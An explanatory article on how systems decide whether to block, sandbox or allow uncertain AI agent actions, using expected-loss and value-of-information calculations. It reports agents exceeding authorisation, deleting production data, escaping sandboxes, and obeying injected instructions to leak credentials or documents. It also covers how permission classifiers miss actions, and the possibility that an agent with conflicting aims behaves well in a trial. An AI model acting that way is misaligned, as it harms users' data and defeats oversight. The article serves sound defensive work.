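# Deciding between blocking, sandboxing and allowing uncertain AI agent actions

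## The choice a system faces when an agent proposes an action

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by operating other software. It might answer email, pay invoices or delete old files from a company's storage. Some of the actions an agent proposes would do damage, and often nobody can tell beforehand which ones. The system around the agent therefore needs a rule for actions whose safety is uncertain. It can block such an action, allow it, or first run it in a contained environment, called a sandbox, and observe the result. Because a sandbox run takes time and costs money, it makes sense only if the result could change whether the action goes ahead.

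### Agents, tool calls and the gate

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) defines an agent as a model that directs its own process and its own use of tools. Unlike a chatbot, which replies and waits, an agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it has finished or needs a person. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, counts four parts in an agent: the model, the tools, a harness (the instructions and guardrails around the model), and an environment, which determines the files, websites and accounts the agent can reach. The stakes are different when an agent runs on a corporate laptop inside a company network than when the same agent runs on somebody's phone.

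The model produces a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments. Other code then performs the operation and returns the result, as Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains. Suppose the manager of a small office asks an agent to tidy up the customer database. The agent reads some of the tables, writes a script that deletes records it judges to be duplicates or dead accounts, and proposes to run it. The tool call contains the name of a database tool and the text of the script, which has not yet run, so the database is unchanged.

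The gate is the part of the system that decides, before a tool call runs, whether to block, sandbox or allow it. Many agents find and call their tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Microsoft pointed out in 2026 that MCP has no built-in point for a policy check before a call executes. Someone therefore has to build the gate. Under the MCP specification, a human should always be able to deny a call, but the application's developer decides how to make that possible.

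Even a well-built gate covers only the calls that pass through it. Some tools run on the model provider's own servers, and they have usually finished by the time the customer's application receives the response. Ordinary programs can also act on an agent's output without a tool call. Course slides from UT Austin describe an unattended grading program that writes directly to the university's course system without a permission check.

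### What the gate sees

The simplest gate is a fixed function. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes one that takes the tool's name, the arguments and the current state of the database, and returns "allow" or "reject" without using a language model. If the gate rejects a call, the agent receives the reason instead of a result and may plan again. If the gate's own code crashes, the call goes through, so that bugs in the gate do not block harmless work. That is defensible for a benchmark, but someone guarding a customer database would probably want a crash to block the call.

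Fixed rules cannot anticipate every script an agent might write, so some gates add a model that reads the call and judges it. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, runs such a classifier as a second gate. According to Anthropic's documentation, fixed rules that deny a call or force a question to the user take effect first. In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier is described as reading the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The designers removed the agent's own explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve a call. They also removed the outputs of earlier tools, since hostile text tends to arrive there. As a result, the classifier cannot check where the agent got its information. If an agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it. In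 the office example, it would read "tidy up the customer database" and the script, but not the query results that led the agent to treat an account as dead.

More context would help, but only partly. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) formally models the probability that a call is wrong as depending on the history so far, the call itself, and the true state of the environment when the call takes effect. The history reveals only part of that state. For example, a customer may reopen an account a minute after the agent last read the table. The agent's aims are even harder to observe. A gate can read the model's written reasons if the designer permits it, but that text also comes from the model under review.

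Tools often carry labels that a gate can use. In the Model Context Protocol (2026), a tool's supplier can mark it as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat, or reaching outside systems, and a tool with no labels counts as potentially destructive. The labels are only hints, so a tool marked read-only may still delete files. They also describe one tool at a time, whereas the danger may come from a combination. A tool that searches email is harmless alone, but much less so in a session where the agent has also read a stranger's web page and can send data out. When Microsoft released its toolkit for checking tool calls, the toolkit checked each call separately and did not yet detect sequences of permitted calls that together did harm.

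### What each response costs when it is wrong

Three quantities describe the office manager's problem. Let *p* be the probability, before any test, that the proposed action is harmful; *L* the loss if a harmful action goes ahead, after any recovery; and *B* the value lost if the system blocks a harmless one. For the clean-up script, take *p* = 2%, *L* = $1,000 and *B* = $20. These figures are illustrative, not measured. The $1,000 covers the staff time needed to restore deleted customer records and the loss from any that can't be restored. The $20 is the benefit of a tidy database, which the manager would have to get some other way if the system blocked the script.

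A single number for risk would not be enough. Zhang and colleagues compare a search, which is easy to repeat, with an irreversible transfer of money, where each has a 20% chance of error. A gate that ranks actions by uncertainty alone would rank the two equally.

Allowing the script costs nothing if it is harmless and $1,000 if it is harmful. Blocking it costs $20 if it is harmless and nothing if it is harmful. The size of *B* depends a good deal on what happens after the block. In Claude Code, the agent receives a reason for the denial and looks for a safer route, so a mistaken block usually requires one retry, according to Anthropic. If no other route exists, the agent cannot complete the task. Retries also give a misguided agent more attempts at the same goal, so the system stops the agent and calls in a person after three denials in a row or twenty in a session.

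Each sandbox run costs *k*, which covers delay, computing and setup, and its result can still be wrong. If the run raises a false alarm over a harmless script, the company loses *k* and the $20. If a harmful script produces a clean run, meaning that nobody observed any harm, the system then allows the script and the company loses *k* and the $1,000.

| Response | If the script is harmless | If the script is harmful |
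|---|---|---|
| Allow | no loss | $1,000 |
| Block | $20 | no loss |
| Sandbox, then allow after a clean run and block otherwise | *k*, plus $20 after a false alarm | *k*, plus $1,000 after a clean run |

As the table shows, sandboxing only postpones the choice between blocking and allowing. Allowing the clean-up script untested loses $20 on average (2% of $1,000), while blocking it loses $19.60 on average (98% of $20). These losses are so close that even modest evidence about the script could change the decision.

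The system can also ask a person. GitLab's *Agent tool governance* lets an administrator set each tool to always allow, always ask or always deny, with tools sorted by whether they read, write or delete. The office manager has information that no gate has, such as which silent customer is about to renew. But Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that people paid less attention to each permission prompt the more of them they saw. Claude Code users accepted about 93% of the prompts, though that figure alone would prove little, since most of what a programming agent proposes is presumably harmless. OpenAI has given the job to a second agent: *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a reviewer that approves or denies actions in the user's place. Approval can also be combined with a sandbox, so that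 the manager sees a list of the customers a trial run deleted, which is much more informative than a script and a button.

### Kinds of sandbox

A sandbox is an environment in which an action can run without reaching the real systems it targets. Four kinds recur in what follows.

An isolated machine is a separate virtual computer or container with its own files and little or no network access. The code actually runs, but the machine contains nothing of value for it to damage. Such machines are quick to create. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) cites a startup time of about 150 milliseconds for E2B, a service that offers them for code written by agents.

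In a dry run, the tool itself shows what it would do without doing it. Kubernetes (2019), a system for managing large groups of servers, runs a dry-run request through all the usual checks and returns the result without saving it. It processes the request only if every connected component that checks or alters requests is marked as having no side effects during a dry run.

A simulated tool stands in for a real one and returns plausible answers. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a customer-service simulator in which a language model, with no database behind it, replies to each call in the real tool's format and keeps its replies consistent with the conversation. The office agent's script would appear to succeed in this simulator even though no customer records exist.

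The last kind is a copy of the real system. The script can change the copy, and the operator can then inspect it and throw it away. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) surveys some similar designs. One of them, DeltaBox, saves and restores an agent's working state within a few milliseconds because it records only what has changed since the last save.

No kind of sandbox suits every action. A system can easily copy a database and test a change on the copy, but it cannot test an email to a customer this way, because the effect depends on the person who reads it. Zhang and colleagues allow sandboxing only for changes that the system can reverse and for tools that offer some form of dry run.

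### A boundary and a test

In most product documentation, "sandbox" refers to a permanent boundary within which the agent does its real work. OpenAI's documentation for its programming agent, Codex, separates the sandbox mode, which sets what the agent can technically do, from the approval policy, which sets when it must ask. Claude Code has a similar boundary that lets the agent write inside the project folder and keeps the network off by default. Anthropic found that permission prompts fell by 84% with this boundary in place.

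A boundary limits the damage an agent can do, but it doesn't determine whether an action within it should be allowed. *Before the Tool Call* notes that a boundary does not enforce spending limits or lists of approved recipients. Anthropic describes a case in which its desktop agent needed access to the company's own servers to function. Hidden instructions in a file led the agent to upload the user's documents to an attacker's account on those same servers, even though the boundary worked as designed. The office agent is in a similar position because its job requires access to the customer database, and any boundary that lets it do the job also lets it delete the wrong customers.

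When sandboxing is an alternative to blocking or allowing an action, it serves as a test. The system runs the action once in containment, a person or a program examines the outcome, and the system then decides whether to run it on the real target. In *Gecko* (2026), a model tries a series of calls on simulated tools and receives feedback before any real tools are used. Each attempt starts from the same saved state, so failed attempts don't affect later ones. Anthropic recommends a manual version of this test for remote tools that nobody has vetted, in which they are run on fake data first.

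### Where the harm comes from

The 2% in the running example covers several ways the script could be harmful. The most ordinary is a mistake by the agent. Anthropic distinguishes honest mistakes, such as taking a shared resource for a private one, from overeagerness, where the agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve. In one incident from Anthropic's internal log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" of a code project. The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. A larger incident in April 2026 affected PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. According to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an agent running a Claude model misread a routine task and deleted the company's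 production database and backups, causing a 30-hour outage. Tom's Hardware reported that the hosting company later recovered the data. *L* would have been much larger without that recovery.

Harm can also come from prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in text the agent reads. The instructions might be in an email that tells the agent to forward the last ten messages to a stranger, or in the notes field of a customer database. Sometimes the user is tricked into giving them to the agent. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic got an employee to paste in a prepared prompt that looked like routine setup work, and in 24 of 25 runs Claude sent the employee's access credentials to an outside address. A gate that compares the action with the user's request would not block this, because the request contained the attack.

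Finally, the agent may have aims that conflict with the user's. When Anthropic introduced its classifier, it wrote that it was not seeing this in practice, though it tests every model it releases for such aims. The company has seen models escape a sandbox to finish their task, which is closer to overeagerness because the models were pursuing the user's aim by a method the user had not chosen.

All of these causes contribute to the same *p*, and a gate that blocks the script prevents the damage whatever the cause. A trial run detects some causes more reliably than others. A script that deletes active customers by mistake will also delete them from a faithful copy, where anyone who compares the tables can see that they are missing. A planted instruction may be absent from the copy, so that the agent behaves well in the trial and badly afterwards. An agent with conflicting aims might recognise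 the trial and hold back. Two scripts with the same 2% risk can therefore deserve different treatment if one is risky because the agent is careless and the other because a stranger can write to the database.

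## Estimating how likely and how costly harm is

### The break-even probability

Suppose for now that the gate has no sandbox and can only allow or block. Allowing a call loses *p* × *L* on average and blocking it loses (1 − *p*) × *B*, so the gate should allow the call when

*p* × *L* < (1 − *p*) × *B*.

Collecting the terms in *p* gives *p* × (*B* + *L*) < *B*, so the gate should allow the call when

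*p* < *B* / (*B* + *L*).

For the clean-up script, the threshold is 20 / 1,020, or 1.96%. The script's 2% chance of harm is just above that, so the gate should block it, which saves 40 cents on average. Stated as odds, the rule is to allow a script only if there are more than 50 harmless scripts for each harmful one, because one bad deletion costs as much as 50 mistaken blocks. A 2% chance of harm means there are 49 harmless scripts for each harmful one.

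In 1970, C. K. Chow worked out a similar rule for character-recognition machines that could decline to name a character, with a smaller loss than from an error. The machine should decline whenever the chance that its best guess is wrong exceeds the loss from declining divided by the loss from an error. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) cites Chow's paper among the earlier work on when to trust a model's answer. Three-way decision theory, which Yiyu Yao set out around 2010, generalises the idea to accepting, rejecting and deferring. The losses from each response in each state of the world determine two thresholds, and the decision maker defers between them.

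Suppose the office manager always judges scripts correctly and each question costs $5 of working time. Asking is cheaper than allowing once *p* exceeds 0.5% (5 / 1,000), and cheaper than blocking until *p* reaches 75%, where blocking also loses $5 on average. The gate should refer every script with *p* between those values to the manager. This very wide range depends on the manager never making a mistake.

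### Base rates

The simplest estimate of *p* is a base rate, the share of comparable actions that turned out to be harmful. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (October 2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues at Northeastern, Carnegie Mellon and UNC-Chapel Hill collected 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions and built 286 tasks from them. They ran every task with four models, at two levels of reasoning effort, in three agent harnesses. The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs, and extra reasoning made almost no difference.

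With *p* at 19.2%, the gate would block the clean-up script. But 19.2% is a rate per run, and a run contains many calls. If each run had ten calls that changed something, and each was equally and independently likely to go wrong, the rate would be about 2.1% per call. With twenty such calls, it would be about 1.1%. The threshold lies between these two rates. The errors are probably not independent, since Lin and colleagues found that errors at different steps of a run tend to occur together. The tasks came from known failures, which raises the measured rate, but the judges looked only for the oversteps specified for each task, which lowers it. Over a third of the oversteps came from tasks in which the forbidden action did no direct harm to anyone's safety or privacy.

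The base rate also depends heavily on how clear the request is. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), agents made unauthorised changes in 4.1% of the runs in which they achieved a clearly stated goal. When the request was ambiguous, in 38.8% of runs they changed data before asking a question. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) reports that agents crossed at least one boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs on server-management tasks with underspecified instructions.

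"Tidy up the customer database" is a vague request, so the manager should look for the harm rate among deletions that this agent proposed after similar requests, rather than an average over everything it does. The company's own log is the best source, but it would need to contain about 150 such deletion scripts, none of them harmful, for the manager to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1.96%.

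### From a score to a probability

A base rate assigns every clean-up script the same probability of harm. A classifier can score each script separately, but a score of 0.02 reliably means a 2% chance of harm only if the scores are calibrated, which means that about 2% of the calls that score 0.02 turn out to be harmful, and likewise for every other score. To check this, the operator labels a set of past calls as harmful or harmless, groups them by score, and compares each group's average score with its share of harmful calls. The average gap, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error.

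If the gaps are large, the operator can fit a correction on one set of labelled calls and test it on another. Isotonic regression, a common method, maps scores to the observed frequency of harm while ensuring that a higher score never gets a lower probability. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation behind the CASEL rule, it cut the calibration error by 94.5% but improved the Brier score, the average squared gap between prediction and outcome, by only 9.3%. Calibration corrects the size of the scores but does not make the classifier better at telling harmful calls from harmless ones.

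The correction holds only while the mix of calls stays the same. Developers often test a classifier on a set in which half the calls are harmful. If its scores are calibrated on that set, a call that scores 0.5 has a 50% chance of being harmful. In an office where only 2% of calls are harmful, a call with the same score has a 2% chance of being harmful, and one that scores 0.9 has about a 16% chance.

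Asking a language model how confident it is brings further problems. Lin and colleagues found that agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. The prompt can also change the answer. In *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026), language models reviewed code and reported a probability. When the prompt included the cost of an error and the resulting threshold, a Mistral model gave the threshold itself as its probability in 37 of 80 cases, compared with none of 80 matched controls. It is safer to ask the model only for *p* and apply *L* and *B* in separate code.

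Some newer classifiers estimate the probability that an action matches each rule in a list, such as "permanently deletes data". In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, Beno (2026) tested 22 of these classifiers on synthetic tool calls. With one-sentence rules, a model called Jev 1.14 flagged only 2.49% of the rule checks where the rule did not apply. But the gate checked every call against 23 rules, so it interrupted 30.6% of harmless actions. Adding examples and counterexamples to each rule reduced this to 4.8% and raised the share of hazards detected from 89.3% to 98.2%.

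Beno, whose company makes this kind of gate, used a cutoff of 0.5 and did not show that the probabilities were calibrated. Even with perfect calibration, a cutoff of 0.5 is right only when *B* equals *L*. For the clean-up script, it would allow a deletion with a 40% chance of harm.

### How well people and classifiers judge

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on human approval. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Claude Code's classifier, which approves or blocks commands in place of the user in auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell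 from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers had nothing at stake, and an office manager guarding real customer records would probably do better. Anthropic also gives no false-alarm rate for this experiment, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Still, ordinary use suggests that people don't read individual permission prompts closely. Claude Code users approve 97% of them but reject 39% of the plans the agent submits. If the manager reviews the clean-up, a plan naming the accounts to be deleted would probably get more attention than another prompt to approve a single command.

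Anthropic had earlier reported that auto mode's classifier raised false alarms on 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by employees and missed 17% of 52 overeager actions. With so few overeager actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something in the session as the user's consent. Trębacz and colleagues report similar results for OpenAI's reviewer, which denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager cases and approved 99.1% of real requests to act outside the sandbox.

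Auto mode did much worse in an independent test. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AmPermBench, a benchmark of 128 requests to cancel jobs, restart services, or delete files and code branches. The requests vary in how precisely they identify the target, and a fixed policy determines which targets the user has authorised. Claude Code attempted 253 actions that changed something. The gate allowed 115 of the 142 unauthorised actions, a miss rate of 81.0%, and blocked 22 of the 111 authorised ones, a false-alarm rate of 19.8%. It therefore blocked authorised and unauthorised actions about equally often.

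### Why the miss rates differ so much

Part of the gap between the 17% and 81% miss rates comes from sampling. Anthropic's 52 overeager actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so dangerous actions that nobody noticed are missing. AmPermBench, by design, places permitted and forbidden targets side by side, such as two jobs whose names differ by a few characters. Ji and colleagues call the benchmark a stress test and warn against comparing its miss rate directly with Anthropic's.

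The classifier also did not check many of the actions. Claude Code lets an agent edit files inside the project folder without a classifier check, on the grounds that users can review and undo such edits later. In AmPermBench, that folder contained the files that list jobs and stored objects, and the agent edited them directly when it could not find the usual command. These edits made up 93 of the 253 actions and 51 of the 115 misses. Among the 160 actions it did check, the classifier still missed 70.3% of those it should have blocked and raised false alarms on 31.9% of those it should have allowed, so checking every action would have solved only part of the problem.

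The largest difference may lie in what counts as harm. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran newer versions of three products on the same benchmark in November. The permission checkers missed 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in OpenAI's Codex. But 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in any tool's output. For instance, a request might ask the agent to delete old files while the answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own, a restriction no checker could have known about.

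When Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating the limits and resubmitted the same actions, the miss rates fell to between 8% and 26%, and false alarms also fell. In 384 new runs with the limits stated, the agents proposed no out-of-scope actions. The added sentences came from the answer key, so they were complete, which an office manager's instructions rarely are. Even so, the manager could write "delete only exact duplicates, and never an account with an open contract" in a few seconds, and this would probably lower *p* more than a better classifier would.

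Some of the remaining misses may not be errors when judged by expected loss. Codex's checker rates how well the user has authorised an action and how much damage the action could do. In one of the runs with stated limits, it approved 16 of 30 out-of-scope actions that it had rated as poorly authorised and of medium risk, nearly always remarking that the action was reversible or small. The benchmark counts each of these approvals as a miss, but a gate that multiplies *p* by *L* might also approve some of these actions.

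An operator who knows both error rates can use Bayes' rule to work out how much an "allow" verdict should lower *p*. The probability that an approved action is harmful is

*p* × miss rate / [*p* × miss rate + (1 − *p*) × (1 − false-alarm rate)].

The table applies this to the clean-up script, starting from 2%.

| Gate and test | Misses | False alarms | *p* after "allow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, employees' sessions (Anthropic) | 17% | 0.4% | 0.35% |
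| Claude Code, AmPermBench (Ji and colleagues) | 81.0% | 19.8% | 2.0% |
| Claude Code, AmPermBench, newer version (Yang and colleagues) | 54% | 37% | 1.7% |
| Codex, AmPermBench (Yang and colleagues) | 93% | 10% | 2.1% |
| Claude Code, newer version, limits stated (Yang and colleagues) | 8% | 2% | 0.2% |

An approval from the classifier is enough to allow the action if the first row describes the office, because 0.35% is far below the threshold, but it is worthless if the second row does. A vague request to delete records resembles the tasks in AmPermBench more than it resembles an average programming session. The newer Claude Code figures are based on only 24 out-of-scope actions, and repeated decisions on those 24 produced 13, 10 and 16 misses.

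The operator needs both the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, because a checker can miss fewer harmful actions by blocking more actions overall. When Yang and colleagues gave Claude Code's checker a stronger model, its misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but its false alarms on 224 harmless actions rose from 23 to 134. The stronger model refused to answer every request that reached the checker's second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block.

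### What a wrong estimate costs

An error in *p* matters only if it puts the script on the wrong side of the threshold. The wrong choice then costs more than the right one by an average of (*B* + *L*) times the distance between the true *p* and the threshold, or $10.20 per percentage point in the running example. If the true figure is 3%, allowing the script loses $30 on average, while blocking it loses $19.40. If the true figure is 1%, blocking loses $19.80 on average, while allowing loses $10. Mistakes near the threshold therefore cost little. Further away, wrongly blocking a script costs at most $20, but wrongly allowing one can cost up to $1,000.

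A manager who is unsure about *p* should use the average of the plausible values. If 0.5% and 5% seem equally likely, the average is 2.75%, so the gate should block the script. Using the geometric mean, about 1.6%, would lead the gate to allow the script because it gives too little weight to the worse possibility.

The other two quantities, *L* and *B*, determine the threshold. With *p* at 2%, the gate should allow the script if *L* is below $980, only 2% less than the original estimate. If *L* were $10,000, the threshold would drop to 0.2%. *B* is smaller if a blocked agent finds another way to do the job. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex does so after more than half of its denials. If a retry costs $1 and works half the time, *B* falls from $20 to $11 and the threshold falls to about 1.1%.

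### Rare and severe losses

*L* is an average over all the ways a harmful action can turn out, so a few very bad outcomes can dominate it. Suppose 99 of every 100 harmful clean-ups cost $1,000, and the hundredth destroys the whole customer list and costs $200,000. *L* is then $2,990 and the threshold 0.66%. Allowing a script with a 2% risk now loses about $60 on average, three times as much as blocking it. At a 2% harm rate, a company would have to run about 1,000 scripts to see 20 harmful clean-ups. Even then, there would be an 82% chance that it had never seen the expensive kind, in which case it would reasonably estimate *L* at $1,000.

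Larger companies face the same difficulty. Trębacz and colleagues tested their reviewer on synthetic cases because, they write, OpenAI's internal traffic contains too few dangerous ones. Synthetic cases can show whether a reviewer recognises a disaster, but not how often disasters happen or how much damage they do. Anthropic had a model grade harm in flagged sessions from 0 to 10, where 7 covers deleting rows from a production database and 10 is irreversible harm to a whole company. This scale ranks incidents by severity, but a 10 may do a thousand times as much damage as a 7, so an average grade is little help in estimating *L*.

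When *L* is high, allowing a call also requires a very low *p*, which is hard to demonstrate. If a harmful call could cost $1 million and blocking a harmless one still costs $20, the threshold for *p* is 0.002%. The operator would need about 150,000 comparable calls without harm to be 95% confident that *p* is below that threshold.

When nobody can estimate the worst losses, an operator can rule them out with a fixed limit. Claude Code's classifier is designed never to approve some actions, such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. The office could refuse any script that deletes more than 50 customer records at once. A single script could then no longer wipe out the customer list, though the manager still wouldn't know how often an agent tries to.

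## Calculating whether a sandboxed run is worth its cost

A gate that can only allow or block must rely on existing evidence. A sandboxed run adds evidence about the particular script, but uses resources. Decision analysts judge whether such evidence is worth gathering by its value of information, which is how much a test lowers expected loss by changing the decision that follows.

### Perfect and imperfect information

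Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) considers a company bidding for a contract without knowing its own costs or its rivals' lowest bid. Howard calculated how much the company should pay a clairvoyant to reveal either number. Learning the rivals' lowest bid was worth 27 times as much as learning the costs, because knowing the costs would do little to improve the company's own bid.

If the office manager knew for certain whether the clean-up script was harmful, the manager could block or allow it accordingly and lose nothing. Without knowing, the manager does best to block it, which loses $19.60 on average. Perfect information is therefore worth $19.60, and no test of the script can be worth more. Linköping University's lecture slides, *The value of information*, give the general rule that perfect information is worth the expected loss of the best action available without it.

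A sandbox gives imperfect information, because it misses some harmful scripts and flags some harmless ones. Raiffa and Schlaifer, in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961, reissued in 2000), developed the theory for valuing imperfect evidence, such as a sample. The analyst lists the possible results, finds the best choice after each, and averages the losses that remain. The value of the test is how much lower that average is than the loss without the test. The net gain is this value minus the cost of the test. Both must be in the same unit, so the manager has to put a price on a few minutes' delay.

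Suppose sandboxed runs flag 80% of harmful scripts (the detection rate, *s*) and 5% of harmless ones (the false-alarm rate, *f*). These rates are illustrative, and *s* would be lower if the agent recognised the sandbox and held back. Of 1,000 scripts with a 2% risk of being harmful, 20 are harmful. Sandboxing flags 16 of those and 49 of the 980 harmless ones. A flagged script therefore has a 24.6% chance of being harmful (16 of 65), and an unflagged one has a 0.43% chance (4 of 935). The break-even probability of 1.96% lies between the two, so the gate should block flagged scripts and allow the rest.

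If both results had fallen on the same side of 1.96%, the run would have been worth nothing, because what the manager learned about the script could not have changed the decision. If a script starts with a 0.1% risk, a flag raises that to only 1.6%, so the gate should allow the script whatever the result. If it starts with a 10% risk, a clean run lowers that only to 2.3%, so the gate should block it either way.

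This calculation is easy to get wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, consider a gate that scores each test by how far it lowers the expected loss of the proposed action. Before the test, that reduction is always zero on average, so the gate would never test anything. In the example, 6.5% of scripts have a 24.6% risk after the test and 93.5% have a 0.43% risk, which averages to the original 2%. The calculation shows a benefit only if it lets the gate choose differently after different results. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026), a benchmark for agents that question people, uses the same principle. It values each hidden fact by how much worse the agent's plan could be without it, and includes control cases in which the fact leaves the plan unchanged.

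### The expected loss of sandboxing

If the gate blocks flagged scripts and allows the rest, its expected loss is

*p* × (1 − *s*) × *L* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *B* + *k*.

The first term is the loss from harmful scripts that the run misses, the second is the loss from harmless scripts that it flags, and *k* is the cost of the run. If *k* is $1, the terms for the clean-up script are $4.00, $0.98 and $1.00, which add up to $5.98. That is $13.62 less than the loss from blocking the script without testing it.

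Sandboxing is cheaper than allowing when

*p* × (1 − *s*) × *L* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *B* + *k* < *p* × *L*.

Collecting the terms in *p* gives the lower limit:

*p* > (*fB* + *k*) / (*sL* + *fB*).

The same steps with the loss from blocking, (1 − *p*) × *B*, on the right-hand side give the upper limit:

*p* < [(1 − *f*)*B* − *k*] / [(1 − *s*)*L* + (1 − *f*)*B*].

For the clean-up script, the limits are 2 / 801, or 0.25%, and 18 / 219, or 8.2%. Below 0.25% the gate should allow the script without a test, and above 8.2% it should block it without one. Because the range is so wide, the manager doesn't need a precise estimate of *p*. The gate should sandbox the script whether the risk is 0.5% or 5%.

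The table shows how the results change when one quantity changes and the others stay the same. The losses are for a script with a 2% risk.

| Case | Allow | Block | Sandbox | Range of *p* in which a run pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | $20.00 | $19.60 | $5.98 | 0.25% to 8.2% |
| *k* = $10 | $20.00 | $19.60 | $14.98 | 1.4% to 4.1% |
| *k* = $15 | $20.00 | $19.60 | $19.98 | none |
| *s* = 50% | $20.00 | $19.60 | $11.98 | 0.40% to 3.5% |
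| *L* = $2,990 | $59.80 | $19.60 | $13.94 | 0.08% to 2.9% |
| *L* = $10,000 | $200.00 | $19.60 | $41.98 | 0.02% to 0.89% |

As *k* rises, the range shrinks from both ends until only the break-even probability is left. There, the run is worth (*s* − *f*) × *BL* / (*B* + *L*), or $14.71 in the example. A run that costs more than that is not worth doing at any level of risk. The formula also shows that a test that flags harmful and harmless actions equally often is worthless, even if it is free. Claude Code's classifier came close to flagging both equally often on AmPermBench.

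### Higher stakes and second tests

Some actions are too dangerous to be worth testing. With *p* at 2%, a run is worth its cost only if *L* is between about $124 and $4,405. If *L* is $10,000, the break-even probability is 0.2%, and a clean run lowers the risk only to 0.43%. The gate should block the script whatever the run shows, so the run is not worth paying for.

Wang and colleagues prove a general version of this result, in which the best response to the same uncertain fact can change from "proceed" to "verify" to "decline without verifying" as the stakes rise. In their example, an agent stored a customer's address 60 days ago. It can send routine printed documents there unchecked but should confirm the address before shipping something valuable. If the item is valuable enough and the available check is unreliable, even a confirmation would not justify shipping, so the agent should decline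 without checking. With a perfect check, verifying stays worthwhile however high the stakes, as long as it costs less than the needless refusals it prevents.

Two tests together can be worth running even when one test alone is not. Suppose *L* is $10,000 and the gate allows the script only after clean results from two tests with independent errors, each as good as the sandbox. The expected loss is then about $11.85, well below the $19.60 from blocking. A gate that planned only one test ahead would never run the first test. When Wang and colleagues let their gate plan two checks ahead on a simulated benchmark, the share of safe actions it allowed rose from 17% to 100%. The second test has to differ from the first, because running the same script again on the same copy of the database would normally give the same result. It could, for example, compare the deleted accounts with the list of unpaid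 invoices.

The second test can also be a person. If the manager always judges correctly and each question costs $5, asking about a flagged script is worthwhile, because blocking it loses $15.08 on average. Asking after a clean run is not, because allowing the script loses only $4.28. Referring flagged scripts to the manager instead of blocking them would save about 65 cents per script, averaged over all scripts.

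A sandboxed run can have a high detection rate and still miss the most expensive harm. The case with *L* at $2,990 includes both the usual, cheaper kind of harmful clean-up and the rare kind that destroys the whole customer list. The table assumes that the run detects both equally well. If it missed every case of the expensive kind, its overall detection rate would fall only from 80% to 79.2%, but the expected loss from sandboxing would rise from $13.94 to $45.94, and the gate should then block the script. The formula should therefore use the share of expected damage that the run detects, which may be far below the share of harmful scripts that it detects.

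### Holding an irreversible action open

So far, this section has treated a block as final, but the gate could often hold the script until somebody knows more. Environmental economists have analysed this choice. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) studied development that nobody can later undo, and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. An analyst who replaces uncertain future benefits with their averages will recommend irreversible actions too often, even for someone who is indifferent to risk. This calculation leaves out the quasi-option value, which is the gain from delaying an action so that later information can be used.

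Suppose a more precise request has lowered *p* to 1% and the gate has no sandbox. On Monday the manager will receive a list of accounts with open contracts, which will settle whether the script is harmful. Running the script today gains $20 with 99% probability and loses $1,000 with 1% probability, for an average gain of $9.80. If the choice is between now and never, the gate should run it now. Suppose a tidy database would be worth only $17 by Monday. Holding the script until then gains $16.83 on average, because the manager will run it only if the list shows it is harmless. Without the list, running it on Monday would gain only $6.83 on average. The $10 difference between the two Monday figures is the quasi-option value. Holding the script is better than running it today, because $16.83 is more than $9.80.

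Waiting has this value only if the outcome is uncertain, the action is hard to reverse, and more information is coming. If the company could restore deleted records exactly and at no cost, running the script today would leave Monday's choice open too. If no list is coming, delay gains nothing, as OECD's *Quasi-option value* points out. The chapter also warns that harm can grow during the wait, as it does with global warming. Similarly, when an agent proposes to close a security hole, the hole stays open while the gate holds the action.

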